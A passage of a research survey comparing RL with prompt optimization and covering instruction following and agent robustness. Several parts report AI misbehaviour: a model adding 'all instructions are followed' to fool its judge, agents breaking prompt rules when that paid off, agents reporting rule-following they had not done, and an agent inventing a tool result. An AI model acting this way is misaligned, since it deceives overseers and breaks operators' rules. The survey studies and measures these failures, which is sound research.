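Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, ran GEPA on Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. On IFBench, GEPA raised the larger model's score from 35.0% to 39.1% and the smaller model's from 24.5% to 31.0%. On AIME 2025, it barely changed the larger model's score, from 47.0% to 46.9%, and lowered the smaller model's from 35.6% to 34.2%.

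They explain the difference by how easily an optimizer can tell a good prompt from a bad one. Suppose it tries N prompts on one problem, with M attempts each, and prompt n succeeds with probability pₙ. The expected variance of the measured scores is

((N − 1) / N²) Σₙ pₙ(1 − pₙ) / M + (1 / N) Σₙ (pₙ − p̄)²,

where p̄ is the average of the success rates. The first term is luck, and the second is the real difference between prompts. If two prompts succeed 20% and 80% of the time, a single attempt with each gives 0.08 for luck and 0.09 for the real difference. If they succeed 40% and 50% of the time, luck contributes 0.1225 and the real difference only 0.0025. The optimizer then needs 49 attempts per prompt just to make the two terms equal.

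Adding more maths problems can make this worse, because a prompt that helps with one problem may hurt on another, so the differences between prompts average out. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a prompt-writing model on just two AIME problems, chosen because their success rates varied most between prompts. The resulting prompt raised the larger model's score on AIME 2025 to 54.0%. It told the model to write down all its thoughts, including doubts and dead ends. GEPA had missed this better prompt and produced one containing details of a particular geometry problem.

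Other gains come partly from putting the answer in the expected form. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model from 85.2% to 90.8% on MATH-500, while a hand-written prompt added only 2 points. GEPA's prompt told the model to output only the final answer after its reasoning and specified conventions such as exact values instead of decimals. RL can teach a model the same habits, which is one reason to optimize the prompt before crediting RL with better reasoning.

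Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, tested a prompt search modelled on GEPA with Qwen3.5-9B. When the model rewriting the prompt saw only failures, accuracy on LiveBench-Math rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. Answers longer than 4,096 tokens counted as failures, so some of this gain may come from shorter answers. On GPQA, the prompt found by the same method lowered accuracy from 65.3% to 62.2%, even though the search had chosen it for its higher score on a separate set of questions.

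### What words can teach and what they can't

If the film agent fails all eight attempts, the attempts give GRPO no training signal. A comment that the page about Forqué is missing still identifies the problem, and an instruction rewritten in response applies to every later question immediately. In the earlier example, one GRPO update raised the probability of the right search only from 25% to about 26.7%. A rewritten instruction can work faster because the model can already follow a direction like "search for the person named in the summary".

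Verbal diagnoses can also be wrong. *Reflective Context Learning* (Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) points out that such diagnoses can be vague or contradictory, and that learning through text shares some problems with training weights. For example, a prompt rewrite based on one odd failure may undo a useful rule, and a fix for a new case may overwrite a strategy that worked on older ones.

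A prompt also takes up context on every call and works only as well as the model follows it. It can describe a skill but can't give the model practice. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' arithmetic task, RL made the model that knew only the backward method far better at using it. Telling the model to work backward would have added nothing, because it already did. But a developer can remove a prompt and get the original model back, with no abilities lost. Some theoretical work treats a change of prompt as equivalent to a change of weights, but according to *Graph-based Target Back-Propagation for Context Adaptation in Multi-LLM Agentic Systems* (2026), nobody has a general account of how the two are related.

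### Lessons kept in memory

*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), from a team at Tencent, keeps GRPO's groups of attempts but replaces the numerical advantage with a written lesson. The model compares good and bad attempts at the same problem, describes what made the difference, and adds, edits or deletes lessons in a list it reads before later problems. Three rounds of learning on 100 maths problems raised DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus's score from 80.0% to 82.7% on AIME 2024 and from 67.9% to 73.3% on AIME 2025. Lessons the model wrote without attempting any problems didn't help.

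The team stresses that these scores beat 32-billion-parameter models trained with RL, and that learning cost about $18 instead of $10,000. But DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus has 671 billion parameters and was already ahead of those models without the lessons. At similar sizes, the lessons raised Qwen3-32B from 29.1% to 33.5% on AIME 2024, while ReTool, an RL-based method, raised Qwen2.5-32B from 29.6% to 67.0%. The team also suggests that the method needs a capable model, because it lowered QwQ-32B's score on a web-search test from 27.5% to 25.5%, but that is a drop of only one question out of 51.

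Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, made a fairer comparison, using one model, Qwen3.5-9B, throughout. The agent worked through a series of related tasks in each of four environments. Between tasks, it could keep records of successful attempts in its context, update its weights with GRPO, or do both. The score for each task came from attempts made before the agent had learned anything from that task:

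| Environment | No learning | GRPO | Records in context | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a software library | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| Managing files through apps | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Measuring things in a simulated laboratory | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Correcting database queries | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

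With only 21 to 44 tasks per environment, GRPO had little to train on. The experiment therefore shows which method learns faster from limited experience, but it doesn't show which would do better after long training. The extra 2.2 points from adding GRPO are also within the likely error. With another way of choosing records, however, GRPO added 6.3 points and helped in all 20 runs.

The records gave the agent facts about the environment, and RL seems to have strengthened a habit of checking that the records had weakened. With records in its context, the agent spent less time looking up how the software worked, but it also skipped checks that the new task required. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted a query without running it first. Adding GRPO restored much of this checking without bringing back the unnecessary lookups. In a task that required asking housemates for their shares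 of a bill, the agent with records alone inspected the result in 6% of attempts and succeeded in 10 of 16. With GRPO as well, it inspected the result in 44% and succeeded in all 16.

### Using RL to write the prompts

Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026), in *RLPE*, used GRPO to train one model to write prompts for another. The writer, Qwen3.5-9B, sees ten of the other model's attempts, marked right or wrong, and writes a prompt that the other model then uses for every question. Its reward is the other model's accuracy on those ten questions. The researchers trained a separate writer for each of three benchmarks. These are the scores of gpt-oss-20b, whose weights never changed:

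| Source of the prompt | Enigmata (puzzles) | BIG-Bench Extra Hard (reasoning) | PlanBench (planning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 34.8% | 15.3% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B before RL | 40.3% | 19.7% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after RL | 51.6% | 27.5% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.8% | 23.0% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.4% | 22.2% | 58.1% |

The trained writer also beat GEPA on the first two benchmarks, but GEPA led on PlanBench with 50.8%. The prompts also helped models from other families. The researchers chose benchmarks on which gpt-oss-20b does much better when it reasons more, and ran it at its lowest reasoning setting. Some of the gain may therefore come from prompts that made it reason longer.

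On PlanBench, prompt text alone raised gpt-oss-20b's score from 5% to between 47% and 58%, so the model already had most of what it needed to solve those problems. This matters for the wider debate about RL because the same rise after training could easily have been mistaken for a new ability.

In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) tested whether a model can learn the general skill of drawing lessons from experience. They used GRPO to train a "reflector" that reads an agent's attempts and rewrites the agent's instructions. The reflector and the agent were both versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the agent's weights stayed fixed. The reflector was trained on some kinds of household and grid-world tasks, then tested on how well it helped the agent with others. It beat an untrained reflector in 11 of 12 comparisons.

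On a task that involved cooling an object and putting it away, the agent succeeded 13.3% of the time with its first prompt, 42.4% with the untrained reflector's best prompt and 49.2% with the trained one's. Most of the gain required no RL. Both reflectors' scores are inflated because the researchers picked the best of ten prompts using the same tasks they reported scores on. Transfer to a different benchmark was mixed. A reflector trained on grid worlds with five attempts per reflection beat the untrained one on four of six household tasks, but one trained with three attempts did worse on all six.

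### When each method wins

Whether a better prompt can match RL depends mostly on the kind of task. Prompts and stored records did best when the agent lacked a fact or rule that someone could write down and reuse across many tasks, such as how to phrase a second search or how an app works. RL did better on maths, where solving a problem takes skill at carrying out many steps. It did better on AIME in the original GEPA comparison and far better in the maths comparison between 32-billion-parameter models.

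Which method does better also depends on the number of attempts. Prompting beat RL in the experiments with a few dozen tasks or a few thousand attempts. In the longer runs by Tiwari and colleagues, RL caught up, and combining the two worked best.

With enough use, RL training can become cheaper than prompting. The Tencent team estimated that its large model with written lessons cost about 2 cents per problem, compared with half a cent for the RL-trained 32-billion-parameter model on fully used hardware. At those prices, the $10,000 spent on training pays for itself after about 670,000 problems. Most of the difference per problem probably comes from model size rather than prompt length, so a comparison using one model would give a different figure. Power sampling, which also needs no training, makes every answer more expensive too.

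A developer without access to a model's weights can't train it with RL but can still optimize its prompts. GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average on the same six tasks from 53.0 to 65.2 at a total cost of $86. Prompts it had developed for Qwen3-8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average to 62.0. Developers can't transfer an RL update between unrelated models in this way.

Practitioners' advice goes somewhat beyond these measurements. The Tencent team recommends a large, unmodified model with written lessons for specialized services with low or irregular traffic, but didn't test such a service. NVIDIA's guide recommends RL for models that succeed inconsistently, but a better prompt may be enough in those cases. Since GEPA costs so little to run, it makes sense to try it first and use the optimized prompt as the baseline for judging RL.

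## Instruction following after reinforcement learning

Developers first adopted RL for language models largely to make them do what users ask. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) credits OpenAI's InstructGPT with showing that RL from human feedback made models follow users' intent more reliably. In 2025, researchers found that models trained to reason often broke simple instructions, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Both findings can be true because the two kinds of training reward different things. A person comparing two responses can mark one down for ignoring a word limit, but a program that checks only the final answer can't penalize that mistake.

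### How a reward for the answer affects other instructions

Suppose a user tells the film agent to keep its whole response under 100 words. If short and long attempts are correct equally often, the reward doesn't push the agent to obey more or less often. If long attempts are correct more often, RL trains the agent to break the limit, much as it trained search agents to make unnecessary searches.

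The reward can also unintentionally train the agent to follow an instruction. If the scoring program reads only the text between two markers, an answer outside them gets no reward, so the agent learns to put its answer between them.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right tags. The rewards did not depend on the language of the reasoning, and the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. They also added rewards based on human preferences for general requests, but only in the last 400 steps of the final RL stage, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

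### Maths problems with extra rules

The best-known evidence that training for reasoning weakens instruction following comes from MathIF, a benchmark that Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*. It has 420 maths problems, from school to olympiad level, each with one to three added rules that a program checks. The 15 rules cover length ("less than 500 words"), wording (a required language or keyword), format (no commas, all lowercase, exactly three bullet points) and the start or end of the response (such as a fixed closing phrase).

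Qwen3-14B did best of the 23 reasoning models tested, obeying every rule on 50.7% of the problems. The rules also made most models worse at maths. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved 52.9% of the problems without the rules and 31.7% with them.

These scores can't tell us what RL did, because the models differ in many other ways. Fu and colleagues therefore trained four Qwen2.5 models themselves on the same set of maths problems. The SFT examples were correct solutions by QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and the RL runs used GRPO with a reward for the right answer. The table gives the share of MathIF problems on which each model obeyed every rule:

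| Model | Before | SFT | SFT, then RL | RL alone | RL alone, with a bonus for reasoning tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0% | 7.9% | 7.9% | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0% | 7.9% | 7.6% | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3% | 7.9% | 7.1% | 8.3% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 7.9% | 7.9% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that both SFT and RL weaken instruction following, but the evidence against RL is weak. Adding RL after SFT changed the result by at most three problems out of 420. RL alone lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 23 problems, which is probably more than chance, but the other three models' scores fell by only two to eight. All four models also followed instructions so rarely at the start that their scores could not fall much.

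In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) also trained a model only on maths, but they started with Qwen3-14B-Base, which was better at following instructions. They tested it on IFEval, a standard set of 541 everyday requests with rules that a program can check. RL raised its IFEval score only from 69.2% to 70.0%, while its AIME 2024 score rose from 13.0% to 55.7%. SFT on a stronger model's reasoning instead lowered the IFEval score to 42.3%. That drop may be exaggerated, because the SFT model scored about 2% on two unrelated tests, which suggests that its answers were hard for the scoring programs to read.

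RL on maths can leave a model's instruction following intact, at least for everyday requests. It may be more likely to make the model break rules attached to maths problems, because those rules can interfere with the long reasoning that RL rewards.

### The effect of thinking at length

RL for reasoning changes a model's weights and usually makes it write more before it answers, and either change could affect how well it follows instructions. Fu and colleagues found that models followed instructions less often when their reasoning was longer. Difficulty could explain this, because harder problems produce longer reasoning and the models also followed instructions less often on them. A better test added the word "Wait" whenever the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model was about to stop thinking, which forced it to continue. On easy school problems, the share of rules it followed fell steadily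 as the number of forced continuations rose from two to eight.

They also continued training this model by RL with different limits on response length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, the share of problems on which it followed every rule rose from 17.1% to 19.0%, but its average score on five maths tests fell from 36.1% to 28.7%. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the share fell to 14.3% and the maths score rose to 39.8%. Apart from the length limit, the reward was the same in both runs. This suggests that the decline in rule-following comes from response length rather than RL in general, although the two runs differ by only 20 problems on this measure.

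If long reasoning pushes the rule too far back in the text, repeating it just before the answer should help. For Qwen3-32B, this raised the share of answers that obeyed every rule from 43.8% to 59.3% but lowered maths accuracy from 70.0% to 63.8%. Fu and colleagues call the loss of accuracy modest, but Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's maths accuracy fell from 51.9% to 30.0%, while the share of rules it obeyed rose by less than one percentage point.

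In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) told models to reason step by step before answering, without any new training. On IFEval, 13 of 14 models did worse, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. Stronger models lost much less. DeepSeek-V3, for example, fell from 85.2% to 84.3%. In the version presented at NeurIPS 2025, the researchers extended the tests to more than 20 models and again found consistent drops.

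Reading the responses showed that reasoning helped with some rules, such as producing valid JSON or using the letter q six times. It hurt when a model focused on the content and broke a simple limit, or added something seemingly helpful but forbidden, such as an English translation in an answer that had to be entirely in another language. The models' attention to the words that stated the rule also fell after reasoning. Part of that decline is automatic, because a model's attention weights add up to 1 and the reasoning takes a share of them.

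One remedy was using a classifier to identify which requests needed reasoning. This raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score to 69.7%, still below its score without reasoning. Having the model review its own answer worked better in some cases. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 63.6% without reasoning, 57.7% with it, and 74.3% when it also reviewed its answer.

Prompting a model to reason changes its instructions as well as how much it thinks. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) instead tested models with a built-in switch for thinking, which kept the weights and the request the same. With thinking on, five Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters lost between 0.55 and 3.52 points on IFEval. Of four of Tencent's Hunyuan models, three gained between 1.5 and 3.3 points and one didn't change.

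The small averages hide larger changes. Between 10% and 20% of the requests switched between pass and fail in the Qwen3 models. In Qwen3-14B, thinking fixed about 26 responses and spoiled about 29, for a net loss of three. Some of these switches may mean little, since even rewording a request without changing its meaning can change a result. The study has no such baseline, but the errors did follow a pattern:

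- Thinking helped with rules that require planning the whole response, such as counting or coordinating its parts. The pass rate for these rose by 5.3 points in the Qwen3 models.
- Thinking hurt with rules about exact form, which one stray comma or extra word can break. The pass rate for these fell by 8.5 points.

Senthil Kumar sorted the rules into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the pattern is unsurprising in those models. But the same grouping held in all four Hunyuan models, where planning rules gained 11 to 20 points and exact-form rules lost 5 to 10. Thinking sometimes made final answers longer, which left more room for mistakes. Among answers of similar length, the loss on exact-form rules shrank to about 2 points.

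Thinking can also help stronger models with complicated requests. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four such models on conversations with an average of six to ten requirements each, counting a response as correct only if it met all of them. With full rather than minimal thinking, GPT-5's score rose from 75.5% to 77.9% and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 58.2% to 63.8%. Most of the gain came from complicated single requests. Both models' scores changed by less than a point on instructions in the system prompt, the standing text that a developer puts before the conversation.

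### Rewarding obedience directly

If the problem is that the reward leaves out the rules, developers can add them to it. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) attached up to six rules to each training request and used GRPO with a reward for every rule the response obeyed. They trained on the 25 kinds of rule in IFEval and 29 new ones. To test whether the skill carried over to other rules, they built IFBench, which has 300 requests with 58 kinds of rule absent from training, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions.

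The table shows what happened to an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model that had already been through SFT and preference training. AlpacaEval measures the general quality of responses:

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| RL with a reward for obeying rules | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| RL with a reward for rules and general quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

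The skill carried over to new rules, but the model also learned to neglect the request itself. One response to a maths problem contained only the required keywords, in bold and repeated over and over. Pyatkin and colleagues then raised the reward for rule-abiding responses that a preference model rated highly and lowered it for those it rated poorly. This restored most of the general quality but lost about three quarters of the gain on new rules. They describe the loss in instruction following as slight, which is more accurate for IFEval than for IFBench.

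To test whether RL was necessary, the researchers trained the same Tulu 3 model with GRPO and with DPO on the same requests. Each DPO pair contained two responses from other models, one that obeyed all the rules and one that broke at least one. GRPO scored 89.7% on IFEval and DPO 79.7%, but on IFBench GRPO scored 30.6% and DPO 29.3%, a difference of about four requests. Most of RL's advantage in this comparison was therefore on kinds of rule that the model had practised.

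How far the skill carried over also depended on the variety of the training rules. A model trained on sentence limits of 20 to 40 did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than one trained on a range covering both. Leaving out all rules about length or keywords lowered IFEval performance, while leaving out rules about capital letters or formatting had little effect. *VerIF* (2025) likewise reports improvement on most kinds of rule missing from its RL data, but larger gains on the kinds it included.

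Long reasoning doesn't seem to prevent this kind of learning. Pyatkin and colleagues applied RL to the Llama-3.1-8B base model, using a prompt that encouraged reasoning and a limit of about 10,000 tokens, and it scored 54.1% on IFBench. The Tulu 3 model, built on the same base, had reached 44.6% with a limit of about 2,000 tokens. The runs differed in other settings too, so the extra reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

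As with maths, GRPO has nothing to reinforce if the model never follows a rule. *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following* (2026) addresses this by first applying SFT to the model's own successes on hard rules, then giving larger rewards for following rules and combinations of rules that the model rarely gets right. In models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, this improved scores by an average of 4.5 points across three benchmarks, and by up to 9.2 points on IFBench, compared with ordinary rewards for each rule.

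Training a model to follow instructions doesn't have to weaken its reasoning. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes training Command R7B with RL on instructions alone, using another language model to check each response against a list of requirements. Command R7B improved on IFEval and also gained 2.0 to 2.6 points on MATH500, although its RL training included no maths.

### Long system prompts and agents

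An agent may have to obey a system prompt through dozens of actions, which is harder than avoiding commas in one response. In a study by He and colleagues, Llama 4 Maverick, a large model from Meta, was trained with a reward of 1 for meeting every requirement on a list and 0 otherwise. In conversations averaging 11 turns, the share of responses that fully obeyed the system prompt rose from 42.4% to 51.5%. The model's IFEval score rose only from 89.9% to 90.0%, because it had little room left to improve.

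Many of these requirements need a language model as a judge, and the model being trained can learn to fool it. In early runs, the trained model added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, and these sometimes misled the judge. He et al. trained a better judge and added a requirement that responses contain no such remarks.

A high score on short rules is weak evidence of how well a model will do in longer interactions. The 30-billion-parameter model that Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) present in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* scored 82.9% on IFBench, compared with 70.2% for the similarly sized Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. But it scored lower than the Qwen model on MultiChallenge, which tests instructions over several turns (45.3% against 60.0%), and on τ²-Bench, which tests agents (58.9% against 81.2%).

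Agent training can make a model worse at following system prompts, just as maths training can make it worse at keeping to word limits. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) from Poolside, a company that makes coding models, warns that without specific training on instructions, RL tends to make agents stop following restrictions in the system prompt, such as which tools they may use. Its discussion of the problem gives no before-and-after scores. The RL reward came from the tests for each task, with small deductions for faults such as malformed tool calls. To address the problem, Poolside added many invented system prompts to the SFT data, with demonstrations that obeyed them while solving the coding task. This improved both obedience and the share of coding tasks solved.

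Agent training seems to harm instruction following less when it comes after RL on instructions. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports that training in this order raised the success rate on a customer-service benchmark by 9.8 points, while the IFEval score held steady or rose. But IFEval contains short requests, so it could miss a decline in how well the agent follows a long system prompt.

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, tested this more directly with agents built on Qwen3.5-4B. The prompt stated rules, such as a limit on calls to an outside service, but breaking a rule could earn more reward than any permitted strategy. RL on the task reward alone made violations more common, even though the rules stayed in the prompt. Shen then subtracted 1 from the reward of any attempt that broke a rule. In principle, an agent does best by obeying only if such a penalty is larger than the extra reward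 from breaking the rule.

The penalty's effect carried over to 32 new tasks in which the evidence and approval requirements changed along the way. Agents from both kinds of training did all the work, but those trained with the penalty finished without breaking a rule 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for those trained on the task reward alone. These are generated tasks with rules that a program can check at every step. Such checks are harder to arrange for a whole company policy.

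Agents still have trouble following company policies. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 65 office tasks governed by manuals of 20 to 124 pages. The agents lost track of details over long tasks, let an unauthorized request override the manual, or ran a required check and then acted against its result. Some also reported following rules they had broken. The benchmark tests agents after training, so it can't show whether RL caused these failures or reduced them.

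### What is known about 2026 models

Several developers now include instructions in RL from the start, so the claim that RL for reasoning makes models disobedient fits some 2025 recipes better than current practice. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), for example, describes a 35-billion-parameter agent whose RL began with rules that a program could check and moved on to using information from long documents. Other developers are trying to make models follow instructions about the reasoning itself. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) describes a method that finds the first point where the reasoning breaks an instruction and trains the model on a correction there. This method improved obedience more than GRPO, which scores whole attempts.

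None of these experiments fully separates the effect of RL from the effect of thinking. Doing so would require testing the same model before and after RL, each time with thinking on and off. Senthil Kumar switched thinking on and off but only in finished models, while Fu and colleagues compared models before and after RL but let the amount of thinking change with the training. Li, Yu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 and found a drop of 1.9 points on IFEval, but they acknowledge that such pairs may also differ in other training. Outsiders can't make the comparison for the largest models of 2026 unless developers release the versions from just before RL.

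## Robustness to changes in prompts, tools and harnesses

A word limit changes what counts as a good answer, but other changes leave the task the same. A developer might rename the film agent's search tool from "search" to "lookup", move the question above the list of tools, or start summarizing old search results to save space. The right answer is still "Spanish", and a robust agent finds it as often as before.

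To measure robustness, researchers run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the change. If success falls from s to s′, they can report the drop, s − s′, or the share the agent keeps, s′/s. These measures can rank agents differently. An agent that goes from 90% to 70% loses 20 points and keeps 78% of its successes, while one that goes from 30% to 20% loses 10 points and keeps 67%. Some changes also make a task harder for any model, so it is useful to test the untrained model under the same change as a control, to see how much of a weakness was there before training.

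### Prompt overfitting

An early warning about changes in prompt format came from Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*. They trained small models to play two text games, one set on a grid and one in a household, and presented the same information about each situation in four formats. One format listed the possible actions, the goal, the surroundings and the inventory on separate lines. The others changed the order, added tags like those in a web page, or used ordinary prose.

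The experiments used PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO that usually compares attempts with a second network's predictions instead of a group average. After RL on the first format alone, two models with 78 million and 780 million parameters succeeded in the household game more than 90% of the time in that format, up from at most 45%. With other formats, success dropped by roughly 30% in the worst cases. Aissi and colleagues call this prompt overfitting.

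RL on all four formats made the scores more even, but none matched the best score from training on a single format. Another version used RL on one format with an extra training term that made the network's internal representations of the same situation more similar across formats. On a fifth format that no version had seen, this version had success rates of 92%, 86% and 76% for the three main models, compared with 77%, 80% and 66% for RL on four formats.

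The representations also suggest that the models already depended on prompt format before RL, and that RL failed to remove this dependence. In the household game, the representations of two different situations in the same format had a similarity of about 0.99 (the maximum is 1), while those of the same situation in two formats had a similarity of only about 0.4 to 0.55. Both figures were nearly the same before RL. These were small, old models that picked from a list of actions without writing any reasoning, and the experiment had no SFT version for comparison.

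### Renamed tools, padded requests and reversed steps

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared SFT and GRPO by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct once with each. The agent answered questions about places in Beijing using 12 tools and a database with invented names and phone numbers. The tasks took one to six steps. For example, to find a place's location from its phone number, the agent had to look up the name and then use it to get the coordinates.

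The researchers then changed one thing at a time. Their detailed results give these accuracies at the end of training, where rows about individual tools are averages over the two or three tools they altered:

| Change | Untrained | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Vague or indirect request | 20.9% | 78.3% | 74.8% |
| Request buried in irrelevant text | 14.0% | 75.2% | 61.0% |
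| Tool renamed with a synonym | 27.2% | 78.5% | 90.3% |
| Tool given a random name | 22.4% | 65.2% | 86.0% |
| Familiar tool name with a new function | 20.8% | 49.8% | 68.7% |
| Tool returns nothing | 19.8% | 55.2% | 62.5% |
| Error message names a replacement tool | 23.1% | 57.3% | 89.1% |
| New discount rule for ticket prices | 29.2% | 72.7% | 92.4% |
| Tool dependencies reversed | 20.2% | 39.7% | 43.6% |
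| Same structure, medical setting | 26.8% | 59.2% | 87.8% |

RL handled renamed tools much better than SFT. When tools had random names such as "Tool_a2fb", the agent had to read each tool's description, and the SFT model lost 17 points while the RL model lost 5. In another test, tools kept their familiar names, but the description of a known tool ruled out its old use, and the agent had to use a new tool instead. SFT had taught the model to choose tools by name, and its rate of calls to the forbidden tool averaged 17.7%, compared with 3.8% for the RL model and 3.7% for the untrained model.

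Lv and colleagues attribute this to the penalties in RL, which they think force an agent to study the tool descriptions. But the tools kept the same names throughout RL too, so an agent could have relied on the names without losing any reward. A likelier reason is that RL changed the model less than supervised fine-tuning did, so the model kept an ability it started with, as in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments on forgetting.

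The results for error messages have a simpler explanation. The tools worked in every SFT demonstration, so the model never trained on a result that called for a change of plan. During RL, the agent's own bad calls produced errors. When a tool reported that it now required mode 3 instead of mode 2, the RL model repeated the call with mode 3, while the SFT model looked up an unrelated phone number. The SFT model had similar trouble with the new discount rule. In one case it correctly wrote that it should divide 18.8 by 0.1, then answered 94, as if it had divided by 0.2, one of the old discounts.

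Rewording the requests had the opposite effect. When the question was surrounded by polite chatter, the RL model lost 30 points and the SFT model only 7. The untrained model lost more than half its accuracy, so RL didn't create this weakness, but SFT reduced it far more. This result is hard to reconcile with the researchers' general account, in which RL agents attend to meaning and SFT agents match surface patterns.

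When the order of steps changed, the RL and SFT models each kept only about 48% of their normal accuracy. A tool that used to find a name from a phone number might now find the number from the name, which requires a different plan, and the models often acted as if the old order still held. The tie depends on when the SFT model is tested, since it scored only 15% on the changed order at step 600 but 40% at step 800. The RL model had reached 41% by step 80. Further training raised its normal accuracy from 74% to 91% but hardly improved its accuracy on the changed order.

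To check that the patterns weren't an artefact of the invented tools, the researchers replaced the distance calculator with a real driving-distance service and trained both models again. The main differences between SFT and RL remained.

### Tasks that can't be done

Lv and colleagues also made some tasks impossible, either by deleting necessary information from the request or by making a tool fail with no substitute. The agent should then say that it can't answer. After a fatal tool error, the untrained model did so 12.2% of the time and the SFT model 0.2%. The SFT model typically gave a distance as if the tool had returned one. The RL model also refused too rarely, but it often noted that the tool was unavailable before inventing an answer. In one case, it proposed to "assume the distance is approximately 10000 meters".

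The reward explains why noticing the problem didn't lead to a refusal. It was

reward = 0.8 × correctness + 0.2 × format,

and every training task had an answer. A refusal in the right format could earn 0.2 at most, while a guess in the same format earned 0.2 if wrong and 1 if right. Suppose four of eight attempts are correct and four are wrong, one of them a refusal. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so GRPO gives the refusal an advantage of −1. If all eight attempts fail with the same format score, the refusal gets zero. It never gets a positive push for being honest.

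The SFT data contained no refusals either, which is easier to fix. The researchers altered 30% of the demonstrations by renaming tools, inserting unexpected feedback, or adding a fatal error followed by a refusal. After training on this data, the SFT model refused after 99.6% of fatal errors. On the ticket-price tool trap, it lost 4% of its normal accuracy, down from 50%. The refusal examples closely resembled the test, so the 99.6% doesn't show that the model can recognize impossible tasks in general. The paper also lists a gain on reversed dependencies, but the SFT scores in that comparison match those from the medical test, so the gain was probably on the medical test.

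This is still strong evidence that much of SFT's fragility came from its clean, uniform demonstrations. The researchers didn't give RL the same variety, so we can't tell whether RL would have gained as much from it.

### Training in many harnesses

A change of harness can alter the prompt, tools, feedback and procedure all at once. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether RL in many harnesses prepares an agent for new ones. They divided a harness into five parts and made three versions of each:

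- The system prompt gave plain instructions, described an imaginary product, or told a story with a role for the agent.
- The tools had their normal names, similar names or meaningless ones, with decoy tools added in the last two cases.
- Tool results came alone or with one of two kinds of irrelevant technical detail.
- The agent saw its whole history, a summary plus the last five turns, or the last three turns with a summary in a separate file.
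- The agent worked freely, had to plan first, or had to plan and also check its progress every three steps.

Five parts with three versions each give 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. The researchers trained on 18 of them, chosen so that for any two parts, every pairing of their versions appeared equally often. Any two parts have 3 × 3 = 9 pairings, so the number of harnesses must be a multiple of 9. A theorem from experimental design also requires at least 11, so 18 is the smallest number that works. The agent attempted each task in two similar harnesses.

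The tests used 18 other combinations and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose harness is much more complex. These are the average scores over three benchmarks of office, research and file-handling tasks, with the new combinations and Claude Code weighted equally:

| Model | RL algorithm | Untrained | RL in one harness | RL in 18 harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 21.9 | 29.8 | 39.0 |
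| Qwen3-4B | PPO | 21.9 | 33.9 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | GRPO | 31.4 | 37.3 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | PPO | 31.4 | 36.3 | 41.9 |

For the smaller model under GRPO, RL in one harness added 7.9 points over the untrained model, and spreading the training over 18 harnesses added another 9.2. With PPO, which used 128 different tasks per update instead of 16, spreading the training over the harnesses added only 3 points more than using one.

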